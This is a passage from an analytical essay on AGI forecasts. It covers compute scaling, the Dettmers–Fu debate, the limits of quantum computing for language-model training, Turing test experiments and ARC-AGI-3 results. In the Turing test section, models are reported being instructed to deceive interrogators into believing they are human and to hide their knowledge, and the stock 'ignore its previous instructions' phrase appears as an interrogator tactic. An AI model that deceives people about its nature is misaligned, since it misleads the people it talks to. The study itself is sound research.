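Heat limits what engineers can put on each square centimetre of silicon, but they can use more silicon. In 2020 Dettmers thought networking would prevent this.

The arithmetic of a common training method is more favourable. Each of N groups of chips holds a copy of the model, processes its own examples and works out how it would adjust the weights. The groups then average their adjustments by passing pieces of them round a ring. Each group has to send

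2 × (N − 1)/N

times the size of the full set of adjustments. For two groups this is 1, for ten it is 1.8, and for ten thousand it is just under 2. The total traffic grows with the cluster, but the load on each connection hardly does.

Clusters still have a maximum useful size. Adding groups leaves each one with fewer examples per step, so it spends more of its time communicating. Using more examples per step avoids this, but beyond some point the extra examples barely improve the step. Larger clusters also break down more often.

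Developers have not hit that maximum at the sizes Dettmers knew. While Meta was training its Llama 4 Behemoth model on 32,000 chips, each chip performed 390 trillion FLOP/s, according to an announcement quoted by the LessWrong contributor Vladimir Nesov. GPT-3 was trained on 10,000 chips, at about 26 trillion FLOP/s each. Each of Meta's chips therefore did about 15 times as much useful work, in a cluster three times the size. If Meta used H100s, faster chips account for a factor of about 8 and better use of them for a factor of about 2.

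### Better algorithms

A forecast based only on hardware assumes that a given amount of computation always gives the same performance. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance in language modelling had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, it would fall by a factor of about 180 over the five years between GPT-3 and Grok 4. Multiplying that by 1,600 gives almost 300,000, far above Dettmers's 10,000.

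The multiplication is too simple, though, because part of what looks like algorithmic progress is a benefit of having more chips. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) explains that many improvements help little in small training runs and much more in large ones. In his example, which uses made-up numbers, a mixture of experts reduces the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 in a run of 10^20 FLOP and by a factor of 4 in a run of 10^25. Dettmers had also counted mixtures of experts in his second allowance.

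Dettmers later gave a small example of what software alone can do. After switching to research on coding agents in 2024, he worked with an 8-billion-parameter model that solved almost none of the programming problems in SWE-bench. It kept getting function names slightly wrong. A program that matched each wrong name to the nearest real one raised the score to 7 per cent, and making sure the model finished its commands properly raised it to 14. He eventually reached 24 per cent, when OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o scored 25.

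The best public record for the largest models is *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which OpenAI's chief scientist released in November 2026. It gives the log-perplexity of the company's base models, which have been pretrained on text but have not gone through the later stages of training. Log-perplexity is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, as Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 50 per cent would score 0.69.

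According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), OpenAI tested the models on its own unpublished code. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, while a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking mathematics. These scores correspond to perplexities of 2.7, 2.5 and 2.1, which are roughly the numbers of plausible next tokens. Such small differences matter because much of any text is easy to predict, so the remaining improvements come from the hard parts.

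Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed 13 models at METR, which evaluates AI systems. They found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

It is unclear how much of this came from better algorithms. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training FLOP on it, which would help separate the effect of algorithms from that of extra hardware. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary research all at once, with plenty of spare computing power. If so, OpenAI's difficulties explain the slow years better than physical limits do, and the faster progress that followed may not last.

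The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz (2026) doubts this in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* but notes that OpenAI tested on only a small amount of text. Kaplan (2026) shows in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that Anthropic's loss has also fallen over time.

The flat part of OpenAI's curve counts just as much against a hardware-only argument. Mowshowitz points out that pretraining hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, though the finished models became far more capable. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever works. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o with OpenAI's reasoning model o3. Their pretraining losses were about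 the same, but GPT-4o scored 127 on a measure of capability and o3 scored 149.

Models whose weights anyone can download show a similar pattern. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimates that, with pretraining quality held equal, reasoning models still improved about 52 per cent as fast as the best open models overall (range 35 to 75 per cent). He is unsure whether this holds for the leading companies' models.

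These gains also depend partly on hardware. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds that progress sped up around the time reasoning models appeared, but developers also began using more reinforcement learning and letting models compute for longer before answering. One of its four measures, a test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration, so some of the new ability may depend on extra computation.

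### "Why AGI Will Not Happen"

In December 2025, Dettmers returned to the subject in an essay called *Why AGI Will Not Happen*. By then he was a professor at Carnegie Mellon University and a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI.

He starts from the claim that computation is physical. A computer has to gather information from different places and then combine it. Smaller transistors reduce the resources needed to combine information, but the resources needed to move it grow with the square of the distance. For instance, a processor's caches are all built with the same technology, but the larger ones are slower because they are further from the circuits that do the arithmetic. He says that a manufacturer could easily build a chip capable of 10^19 FLOP/s, but no memory could supply it with data fast enough.

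He thinks the transformer is already close to physically optimal because it gathers and combines information in about the simplest way. Attention gathers information from across the text, and the layers between the attention layers combine it. Researchers can still refine this design, but he expects diminishing returns.

His next premise is that steady progress in any field takes exponentially growing resources. He gives the example of particle physics, where increasingly expensive experiments have mostly ruled theories out. In AI, GPUs used to improve exponentially too, which offset the growing need for resources. He argues that this no longer happens, because GPUs reached their best performance for the money around 2018 and have since gained only from one-time improvements, such as faster memory and 8-bit and 4-bit arithmetic. He expected improvements in how chips are connected in a rack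 to run out in 2026 or 2027. He concluded that developers had "maybe one, maybe two more years of scaling left".

The rest of the argument concerns the meaning of AGI, which Dettmers now says must include physical work, in his view the largest part of the economy. Robots learn according to scaling laws similar to those of language models, but data from the physical world costs too much to collect. He argues that factories are already automated where automation is profitable, and that many of the remaining jobs, such as sewing sleeves onto T-shirts, are not worth automating. An AI that tried to improve itself would face the same rising costs as human researchers, so it could fill gaps in what AI can do but would not set off runaway improvement.

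He does expect AI to be useful everywhere, and thinks countries should concentrate on using good-enough models, as he says China does. In January 2026 he wrote that AI agents should write more than 90 per cent of code and text.

*Why AGI Will Not Happen* does not mention quantum computers, which in 2020 were "the only real possibility" he saw. Five years later he ruled out AGI altogether, without explaining why he had dropped the exception. His definition of AGI had also changed, from a machine that makes no silly mistakes to one that can also do physical work, and a faster computer of any kind would not by itself supply the missing robot data. A reader commenting on the essay complained that he had also ignored analogue devices such as memristors, electronic parts whose resistance stores a value, which might be far more efficient than GPUs.

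The claim about 2018 is too strong. At the same 16-bit precision, a dollar buys several times as much speed as it did then, though some of the gain comes from using more silicon and power. His prediction of a plateau has fared worse. He called 2025's scaling improvements unimpressive, which fits the flat part of OpenAI's curve, but the curve steepened about two months after he published.

### Dan Fu's reply

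Dan Fu answered that month with *Yes, AGI Can Happen*. Fu teaches at the University of California, San Diego, and works at Together AI, a company that rents out GPUs. He leads its team that writes kernels, the small programs that run on GPUs. Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarises his case. He accepts that the constraints are real but thinks today's systems are nowhere near them.

His main evidence is that developers waste most of their hardware's capacity. Leading training runs often achieve only about 20 per cent of the chips' top speed, and systems that answer users often achieve less than 10 per cent. He expects large gains from designing software and hardware together and from training in 4-bit arithmetic. He also says that models lag behind hardware. The models people were using in 2025 had been trained on older chips, and clusters of more than 100,000 of the newest chips had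 barely begun to contribute. He argues that AI is already useful enough to transform difficult work, including his own, since models can write fast GPU kernels with a person guiding them.

The Llama 4 run makes it possible to estimate how much room this leaves. If Meta used H100s, 390 trillion FLOP/s is 20 per cent of their 8-bit top speed, but it is also 39 per cent of their 16-bit top speed. So part of the waste Fu describes is a benefit that 8-bit arithmetic promised and did not deliver. Suppose a developer doubled the 20 per cent to 40, switched to B200s running in 4 bits (4.5 times as fast on paper) and used 100,000 chips instead of 32,000. Together these would give

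2 × 4.5 × 3.1 ≈ 28

times as much computation per day.

A factor of 28 is a lot of room, but Epoch AI's figures show training compute growing by a factor of 4 to 5 a year, and at that pace the room lasts a little over two years. Dettmers had allowed one or two years. The two men disagree less about the next few years than the titles of their pieces suggest, and Fu's gains, like the features Dettmers lists, are mostly one-time.

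In a January 2026 debate on The MAD Podcast, *The End of GPU Scaling?*, they agreed that AI's effects would depend on how widely and how well people used it. Fu said that agents had crossed a threshold even in writing kernels, which he regards as an especially hard test. If so, AI can help recover the wasted speed that his argument relies on.

### Power, memory and money

Electricity is the most obvious constraint on larger training runs. If training compute grows 4.5-fold each year and the work chips do per watt grows 1.4-fold, the power needed for a run of fixed length grows about 3.2-fold each year (4.5/1.4). If a single run used one gigawatt in 2026, a run in 2029 would need about 33 gigawatts, roughly a fifteenth of the average electricity consumption of the United States. Longer runs would need less power, but developers don't want to wait years for a model.

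Memory limits the size of the models that companies can afford to serve. A model with 20 trillion parameters takes up 20 terabytes at one byte each, while a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips holds about 13 terabytes. In *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform*, Nesov expected Google's newer systems, which have 50 terabytes of memory across 256 linked chips, to make models of that size practical around the end of 2026. Nvidia's competing system would hold 150 terabytes, but he did not expect companies to have enough of these systems until late 2028 or 2029. Dettmers doubts that even a superintelligent AI could speed up the development and manufacture of this kind of memory by much.

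Developers may run out of money for larger systems before chips reach their physical limits. Nesov expects growth to slow once a single training system costs about $100 billion, because developers would then have to wait for better chips. If performance per dollar improves by 30 per cent a year, a tenfold increase in computing power on a fixed budget takes almost nine years, compared with about eighteen months at the recent pace. He assumes that reliable AI agents will not exist by then, presumably because revenue from their work could fund larger systems.

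## Would a quantum computer learn language faster?

If larger classical systems become too expensive, a quantum computer that trained models in far fewer steps could be an alternative. *Quantum + AI = Quantum AI* (2026), by Caltech particle physicist Maria Spiropulu and Hartmut Neven, who leads Google's quantum laboratory, makes the strongest current case for combining quantum computing and AI. They argue that AI with access to quantum hardware will have abilities that AI on classical hardware lacks. They predict that AI will have turned into "Quantum AI" by its hundredth birthday, which is 2056 if counted from the Dartmouth workshop of 1956.

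Part of their argument is that every computer stores information in matter, so physics determines which operations it can perform. Quantum physics allows more operations than classical physics, so they expect the most advanced AI to use the extra operations eventually. They may well be right, but this argument doesn't show that those operations help with any particular task, such as choosing the next word of a sentence.

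They estimate that a classical supercomputer would need trillions of years to factor a 2,048-bit number, and a large quantum computer only hours. They also say quantum computers could simulate matter inside a fusion reactor, process signals from quantum sensors, and find better solutions to some optimisation problems. Few of their examples involve language. They ask whether the theoretical advantages of quantum machine-learning methods in general matter in practice, and answer, "We don't know yet."

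They also speculate that consciousness may arise whenever a quantum system enters a superposition. They suggest testing this by linking a brain to a quantum computer. So far, the only evidence they cite is unpublished data in which some isotopes of xenon are stronger anaesthetics than others.

The physicist Chad Orzel argues in *Quantum Is Not the Answer to AI* (2025) that quantum computers speed up only a narrow class of problems. They can run other programs too, but those take as many steps as on an ordinary computer, and each step is much slower. So a quantum computer could learn language faster only if some computationally demanding part of the learning belongs to that class.

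### Search, optimisation and sampling

Grover's algorithm finds one marked item among N in about √N steps, where a classical search needs about N. For a trillion items, that means about a million steps. Slow hardware can easily cancel this quadratic speedup, and an error-corrected quantum computer is slow because each reliable operation involves many physical operations and measurements.

Suppose a classical chip checks a billion items per second and a quantum computer needs a millisecond per step. The quantum computer wins only if

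√N × 10^-3 seconds < N × 10^-9 seconds,

so N has to be above 10^12, where both machines take about 17 minutes. But the classical search is easy to share out. With 100,000 chips, the break-even point rises to 10^22 items, and the quantum computer needs more than three years to get there. Adding quantum computers helps less, because a hundred of them together are only ten times as fast as one. Acampora and colleagues report that quadratic speedups are hard to realise at practical sizes once the estimates include error correction.

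A network with 1,000 one-bit weights has 2^1000 possible settings, and a blind search using Grover's algorithm on a quantum computer would still need about 2^500 steps to find the best one. Language models are instead trained by gradient descent, which takes far fewer steps because it follows the slope of the error.

Other quantum optimisation methods exploit the structure of a problem. Decoded quantum interferometry, one of those Spiropulu and Neven cite, finds better approximate solutions to a problem about polynomials than any known fast classical algorithm. On a second problem, satisfying as many logical constraints as possible, it beats general-purpose classical methods but loses to a solver tailored to that problem. Neither problem resembles learning from text.

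Quantum computers can also draw samples from some distributions that classical computers probably can't sample from. Researchers have used classical computers to train quantum models of this kind with a thousand qubits, but nobody knows whether the models capture any distribution that people care about. Language models can already sample text on classical computers by calculating a probability for every token in the vocabulary, picking one at random in those proportions, and repeating.

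### Linear algebra and its conditions

Neural networks do a lot of linear algebra, for which the quantum speedup can be exponential. The best-known algorithm is HHL, which Aram Harrow, Avinatan Hassidim and Seth Lloyd published in 2009. It solves the equation Ax = b in a time that depends on log N, where A is an N × N table of numbers and b is a list of N numbers. When N is a trillion, log₂ N is about 40.

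Aaronson warned in 2015 that this speed comes with fine print. Acampora and colleagues now state four conditions:

- **Data access.** The computer must be able to look up the entries of A in superposition and prepare b as a quantum state, both very quickly. For ordinary data this usually requires quantum random access memory (QRAM), and how to build it is an open problem.
- **Conditioning.** The running time grows at least in proportion to the "condition number" of A, which measures how much a small change in b can change x. If this number is large, the speedup disappears.
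- **Precision.** Estimating a quantity to within ε takes between 1/ε and 1/ε² repetitions.
- **Readout.** The answer x is a quantum state, so the user gets only a little of it from each run. Reading all N entries takes at least about N runs, which cancels the gain.

An algorithm that meets the conditions may still have no exponential advantage. In 2016, Iordanis Kerenidis and Anupam Prakash published a quantum algorithm for recommending products to customers. It was exponentially faster than any classical method then known. Two years later Ewin Tang, an undergraduate working with Aaronson, found a classical algorithm that came close to matching it.

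The quantum algorithm assumed that the data were stored in a structure that made quantum states easy to prepare. Tang noticed that the same structure lets a classical computer pick entries at random, with large entries more likely. If a few underlying tastes explain most of what customers like, so that the table has "low rank", a modest random sample is enough to make recommendations. Researchers extended this "dequantisation" to regression and other low-rank tasks. Quantum computers may keep a smaller advantage on these tasks, because the classical algorithms' running times depend on high powers of the rank and the precision. HHL could also keep its exponential advantage for tables that are mostly zeros but have full rank. It is not known whether any practical learning problem has such a table and data that load efficiently.

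The same conditions apply to the boldest training claim that Spiropulu and Neven make. They compare the effort of training a network with about n weights on n examples:

classical: t × n², quantum: n + t × log n,

where t is the number of passes through the data. For n = 10^12 and one pass, the classical figure is 10^24, roughly three times what GPT-3 took. The quantum figure is about 10^12, nearly all of it for loading the data once. But the algorithm works only for certain kinds of network and needs QRAM, and they acknowledge that nobody knows how to build a fault-tolerant QRAM at reasonable cost. A trillion trained weights also cannot come out of the machine in log n steps, so the user could get only a few predictions or summary figures at that speed.

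### Getting the text into the machine

Large language models learn from trillions of tokens, and a quantum computer would have to load them too. If it loaded one token per microsecond, a single pass through 15 trillion tokens would take 15 million seconds, or about 174 days, without any time for learning. That is more than twice the 73 days that Grok 4's whole training run may have taken. A classical cluster avoids this delay by giving each group of chips its own share of the text to process in parallel.

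QRAM would help with later passes, because the data would already be stored in it. A further drawback is that the classical processors needed to keep a QRAM running could often do the original task themselves, as Zhao, Zlokapa and colleagues point out in *Exponential quantum advantage in processing massive classical data* (2026).

### Why trainable quantum networks are often easy to simulate

Another approach is to replace the neural network with a quantum circuit and train the angles of its gates. To adjust an angle, researchers need to know how the error changes with that angle, and they estimate this slope by running the circuit many times. In many circuits the slopes shrink exponentially as the number of qubits grows, an effect researchers call a barren plateau.

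If a typical slope is about 2^(-n/2), measuring it takes about 2^n runs, since the number of runs grows with the square of the precision. For 50 qubits that is about 10^15 runs, so finding the slope for one angle would take 36 years at a million runs per second. Classical networks use backpropagation, which finds the slopes for all the weights at once with little more computation than running the network takes, and no one has found an efficient quantum equivalent.

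Some circuits avoid barren plateaus because their design confines the computation to a small part of the space of amplitudes, but a classical computer can often keep track of that part. For many designs, according to Acampora and colleagues, a proof that a circuit has no barren plateaus comes with an efficient way to simulate it classically. Some models are trainable even though no known classical method can imitate them, and researchers are trying to work out what these models have in common. On standard data sets, no quantum model has shown a practical advantage over a well-tuned classical one. The grammar-based language circuits from Cambridge Quantum and its successor remain untested at the scale where ordinary language models are strongest.

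### An exponential saving in memory

The newest theoretical result is more favourable to quantum computers, and it needs no QRAM. Zhao and colleagues, who include Neven, call their method quantum oracle sketching. The computer reads one random example at a time, slightly rotates the part of the quantum state that corresponds to it, and then discards the example. After enough examples, the rotations add up to a good approximation of an "oracle", a subroutine that other quantum algorithms can use to look up the data in superposition.

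They prove that a quantum computer can sort items described by D features into two classes, even if its size grows only as a power of log D. Given the same number of examples, any classical machine with less than about D^0.99 units of memory must fail at this task. They prove similar results for solving linear equations and for summarising data in fewer dimensions. Unlike most claims of quantum advantage, these results don't depend on unproved conjectures about which problems are hard.

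The quantum advantage, however, requires sparse, well-conditioned data, and the item to classify must not lie too close to the boundary between the classes. The proof that classical machines fail uses specially constructed data, so a classical method may do better on real data. Most importantly, the saving is in memory. A classical computer with enough memory to hold the data needs about the same number of steps, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that it may be faster in practice. Fifteen trillion tokens take up about 60 terabytes at four bytes each, which fits on a few hard disks.

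One of their tests does involve language, sorting film reviews into positive and negative. They estimated from simulations that fewer than 60 reliable qubits could replace up to a million times as many stored numbers. But that is at most 60 million numbers, or 240 megabytes at four bytes each, so the classical version would run on a phone. The classifier separates lists of word features with a single flat boundary and does not generate text. Zhao and colleagues mention predicting the next word as an example of a learning task, but none of their theorems covers it.

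Loading also remains slow. To query an oracle with N entries Q times with total error ε, the method needs about N × Q²/ε examples. With 15 trillion entries, ten queries and an error of 0.1, it needs 1.5 × 10^16 examples, which would take about 475 years at one per microsecond. Many of the rotations could happen in parallel, which might shorten this a lot, but nobody has worked out by how much.

In *Practical Considerations for Processing Massive Classical Data via Quantum Oracle Sketching*, Markidis (2026) tried to adapt the method to existing machines, using DNA sequences as data. The quantum state has to survive until all the examples have arrived, and the machine has to accept new data during a calculation, which current quantum services generally don't allow. Markidis therefore prepared the rotations in advance on a classical computer. This gives up the guaranteed memory saving, and the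 circuits were still too long for current hardware.

### Neven's law since 2019

Dettmers relied on Neven's law to predict that quantum computers would overtake classical ones in 2035. Quanta Magazine's *A New Law to Describe Quantum Computing's Rise?* (2019) describes the law's origin. In December 2018, Google's researchers could use a laptop to reproduce a calculation by their best quantum chip. In January they needed a powerful desktop computer to match an improved chip, and by February they were borrowing time on Google's server network.

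Neven explained this with two exponentials. Simulating n qubits takes resources that grow as 2^n, and he said the quantum chips were also improving exponentially. Andrew Childs, a quantum computing researcher at the University of Maryland, doubted the conclusion because classical chips and algorithms were improving too. The article also quoted Aaronson on the field's progress, but he explained in *Quanta of Solace* that he had not meant to endorse the law and was reluctant to fit any curve to numbers that had not yet gone much above 50.

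His caution was justified. Google's best-known sampling experiment used 53 qubits in 2019. *Quantum computational advantage in random-circuit sampling on IBM superconducting quantum computers* (2026) lists later ones with 67, 83 and 98. The number of qubits hasn't doubled even once since 2019, whereas doubling every year would have brought it to almost 7,000. Adding about six qubits a year still multiplies the computation needed for brute-force simulation by about 64 each year, which is very fast but ordinary exponential growth. Lower error rates have also allowed longer circuits, which the qubit count doesn't reflect.

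Classical competitors rarely use brute force, either. Google estimated in 2019 that its 53-qubit task would take a classical supercomputer 10,000 years. Qiu, Qing and colleagues (2026) recount in *Classical sampling of verifiable graph-state quantum advantage experiments* that other researchers cut the time to days, then hours, then minutes, and finally produced better samples than the quantum chip in less time.

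The latest round took four months. On 30 July 2026, IBM and the University of Chicago announced that the field was "firmly in the quantum advantage era". Their method, the subject of *Sampling hard circuits with verifiably high fidelity* (2026), detects errors and throws away faulty runs, so that the experimenters can vouch for the samples without simulating the circuit. Classical researchers soon calculated the exact probabilities for the first such experiment. Qiu and colleagues then beat the two that were left, using eight graphics chips:

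| | 70-qubit experiment | 64-qubit experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Time on quantum hardware | 1,950 s | 870 s |
| Time on eight graphics chips | 1,265 s | 864 s |
| Quantum fidelity (1 is perfect) | 0.37 | at least 0.349 |
| Classical fidelity | exact | at least 0.908 |

The experimenters had estimated that a classical computer would need up to 10^25 seconds for the 70-qubit task. But the qubits are so strongly entangled that measuring half of them gives completely random bits. Qiu and colleagues drew those 35 bits at random and then calculated the state of the other 35 qubits, which takes 2^35 amplitudes instead of 2^70. They expect this method to become impractical between 80 and 90 qubits, so quantum hardware may soon outperform classical computers again on tasks of this type.

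### What error correction costs

Dettmers also feared in 2020 that the overhead of error correction would grow exponentially. Theorists had shown in the 1990s that it can grow much more slowly if the error rate of the physical qubits is below a certain threshold. Adding qubits removes more errors than it introduces only when the error rate is below that threshold.

In a common scheme called the surface code, a "logical" (reliable) qubit of distance d consists of d² physical qubits, plus others that check them. Its error rate falls exponentially as d increases. If a code with d = 7 fails once in 1,000 cycles, and every increase of 2 in d halves the failures, then reaching one failure in a trillion cycles takes 30 halvings. That raises d to 67, and d² from 49 to 4,489. Reducing errors by a factor of a billion therefore takes about 92 times as many qubits.

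Experiments now support the theory. In 2023, a larger code on Google's hardware had an error rate only about 4 per cent lower than a smaller one. Google has since shown the exponential fall in error rate with codes of distance 3, 5 and 7, according to *Real-Time Quantum Error Correction System Stack* (2026). That experiment only stored information, and for the main result the researchers worked out the corrections afterwards.

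*Experimental validation of a compact fault-tolerant architecture for trapped ions* (Berthusen, Lavasani and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment at the company Quantinuum that encoded two logical qubits in 20 physical ones on Helios, a 98-qubit machine. The measured error rate was 4.6 × 10^-5 per logical qubit per cycle, between a quarter and a fifth of the rate for a 10-qubit code. In November, *'A new record in quantum error correction'* (Hughes, 2026) reported a record failure rate of 0.0005 per cent on Helios, though rates from different experiments may not be comparable.

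At an error rate of 4.6 × 10^-5, a computer with 100 logical qubits would have an error about every 220 cycles. Berthusen and colleagues are aiming for rates of 10^-6 to 10^-8, which they expect to be enough for some valuable calculations. They say that factoring and precise chemistry need much lower rates.

Announcements of logical qubits need care, because some codes only detect errors:

| Experiment | Logical qubits | Errors |
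|---|---|---|
| Quantinuum, stored information | 2 | corrected |
| Quantinuum and JPMorganChase, largest optimisation run | 12 | corrected |
| Infleqtion | 30 | detected |
| QuEra | 48 | detected |

A machine that only detects errors has to discard the affected runs, and the share that survives shrinks as calculations get longer. IBM's 70-qubit experiment, which relied on detection, kept one run in a thousand. Infleqtion's machine, which holds 30 logical qubits in 80 atoms, also relies on detection, according to Ivezic (2026) in *Infleqtion 30 Logical Qubits Rely on Error Detection*. Quantinuum and JPMorganChase ran HHL as well as the optimisation algorithm. According to Quantum.world's *The Daily · Saturday 21 November 2026* (2026), the researchers did not establish that the whole computation was fault-tolerant.

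So the condition Dettmers doubted looks likely to hold, but the growth he assumed has not appeared. In their roadmaps, the main manufacturers promise 100 to 200 logical qubits within three to five years. If they reach 200 in 2031 and then double the number every year, they will have 3,200 in 2035. Even at an optimistic one operation per logical qubit per microsecond, that is 3.2 billion operations per second, and a single Nvidia B200 does about 700,000 times as many.

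A quantum computer of that size could still beat every classical machine at factoring, because Shor's algorithm saves so many steps. So the 2035 date could turn out right for some special tasks. No known algorithm for training on text saves enough steps to make up for the slower hardware.

### Molecules and materials

The case for quantum computers is much stronger in chemistry and physics, where the systems being predicted are themselves quantum. Quantum Frontiers' *Can AI Predict the Quantum Universe?* gives the example of FeMoco, the part of an enzyme that turns nitrogen from the air into a form living things can use. Nobody fully understands how its electrons are arranged. A classical AI model might be able to learn such things, but it lacks accurate examples, and laboratory experiments are too slow and unreliable to supply enough.

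A quantum computer could calculate examples for a classical model to learn from. The classical model would then make its own predictions, so the AI would still run on ordinary chips. The essay also considers whether some natural signals are too complex for even a well-trained classical model to predict. Google may have produced an artificial signal of this kind in 2025, when it measured how information spreads through a random quantum circuit.

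This programme is uncertain too. Acampora and colleagues note that experts disagree about whether quantum computers have a general exponential advantage in finding a molecule's lowest-energy state. When researchers tuned a classical model with a few quantum-computed energies, it improved for some systems but not others. Classical methods also keep improving with the help of AI. The evidence for a quantum advantage is stronger in predicting how quantum systems change over time and in learning directly from quantum states produced by a sensor or experiment.

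None of this applies to text, which the learner receives as ordinary symbols. People wrote it, and they are bad at factoring and the other tasks where quantum computers excel. If language depended on fast quantum computation, one might expect people to have some talent for those tasks.

For now, classical AI does more for quantum computing than the other way round. Google's AlphaQubit, for instance, uses the same type of network as large language models to work out which errors have occurred in a quantum chip. Spiropulu and Neven suggest using AlphaEvolve, a coding agent from Google DeepMind, to search for efficient quantum circuits. If that works, AI on digital computers will contribute to quantum AI much as Goertzel suggested in 2021.

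## What classical machines now do, and what AGI forecasts assume

No quantum computer has yet run a language model that people would choose to use. Models on ordinary chips have taken several of the tests that forecasters and sceptics proposed in advance, the oldest of which is the Turing test.

### The Turing test

Turing had expected machines to pass his five-minute test by about 2000. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran his game with modern models. An interrogator exchanged typed messages with a person and a machine at once, on a split screen, and after five minutes had to decide which was the person. The players were 126 undergraduates at the University of California, San Diego, and 158 workers from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. They played 1,023 usable games, with a median of eight messages each.

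Some models received a short instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human, along with background such as recent news. Others also received the persona of a nerdy, introverted 19-year-old who uses slang, leaves out full stops and mostly answers in fewer than five words. The software delayed every reply to imitate the time a person takes to read, think and type. Jones and Bergen included ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, to check that interrogators were paying attention.

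The table gives the share of games in which the interrogator took the machine for the human.

| Machine | Undergraduates | Prolific workers | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

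With the persona, GPT-4.5 beat a real person in almost three out of four games. Turing's date was therefore about 25 years too early. He had also thought 10^9 bits would be enough, while Llama's 405 billion weights take up about 6.5 × 10^12 bits at 16 bits each.

His pass mark was also rather low, since the machine has to fool only 30 per cent of interrogators. ELIZA reached 27 per cent among the Prolific workers, partly because some of them thought an AI would never be so rude. Jones and Bergen instead used 50 per cent, the rate expected if interrogators guess at random. GPT-4.5 with the persona scored significantly above 50 per cent in both groups.

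Some of this may have come from the slang. Jones and Bergen argue that a model cannot win by superficial tricks alone, because in every game it has to seem more human than a real person. But eight short messages give neither witness much room to show anything except style. Interrogators made small talk in 61 per cent of games and asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. They identified witnesses most accurately when they wrote something strange or told the witness to ignore its previous instructions. Interrogators had come to see not knowing something as a sign of being human, so a good model had to hide what it knew, much as Turing expected a machine to make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic. Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures how humanlike a machine seems, which is related to intelligence but not the same.

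The undergraduates may have done better than the Prolific workers because they could ask about campus life. Researchers in Finland expected their language and culture to give judges a similar advantage. However, *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports that in 36 games, the judges' final verdicts were right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided 3 times. The model met the criterion the researchers had registered beforehand, but 36 games are too few to rule out that the judges had a moderate ability to spot the machine.

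These experiments do not refute Penrose or Landgrebe and Smith. Penrose wanted far more probing than five minutes allows, and Landgrebe and Smith ask for speech, gestures and conversations of any length. Jones and Bergen themselves suggest longer games, expert interrogators and rewards for correct verdicts.

### Games without instructions

Landgrebe and Smith also predicted that constantly renewed tests would expose machines. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) comes close to the kind of test they had in mind. It presents 135 small video games, most of them private, that its designers tried to make unlike one another and unlike any existing game. The player sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells, has a handful of possible actions, and isn't told the rules or the goal. The games contain no words, numbers or cultural symbols, so training on internet text helps a model little.

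The foundation reports that humans can solve every game. Ten members of the public tried each one, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level.

The score depends on how quickly the player works out what to do. If a typical successful human needs h actions for a level and the AI needs a, the AI scores

min(1.15, h/a)²

for that level, and later levels count for more. An AI that takes twice as many actions as the human gets 25 per cent, and one that takes ten times as many would get 1 per cent. In a game with five levels, an AI that matched the human on the first level and then got stuck would score about 6.7 per cent.

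When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, the four leading models scored between 0.10 and 0.50 per cent, so they mostly failed even the introductory levels. In May, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 per cent, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8 per cent in July.

OpenAI was puzzled that a model which had solved open problems in mathematics did so badly at simple games. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* explains part of the reason: the standard software connecting the model to the game discarded the model's reasoning after every action. OpenAI kept the reasoning between actions and had the model summarise older material when it ran out of room. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that these changes tripled the model's scores. ARC Prize replied that it excluded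 company-specific settings from its official scores to keep the comparison between models fair.

Since September it has reported scores for both a standard and an adapted setup. In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted setup also preserves the model's hidden reasoning.

| Model (2026) | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
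| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 79% | 97.7% |

The September figures are from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Mowshowitz reports ARC Prize's scores for GPT-6.2 Astra in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) and Fable's 79 per cent in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026). The 97.7 per cent is from ARC Prize's *Results*, which does not label the setup, but the setup cannot be the standard one.

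Many people compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9 per cent with its predecessor's 7.8 per cent, although the two scores come from different setups. The Next Web admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that it made this mistake in its own coverage. With both models on the standard setup, the score rose from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent in about two months, which is still a very large gain.

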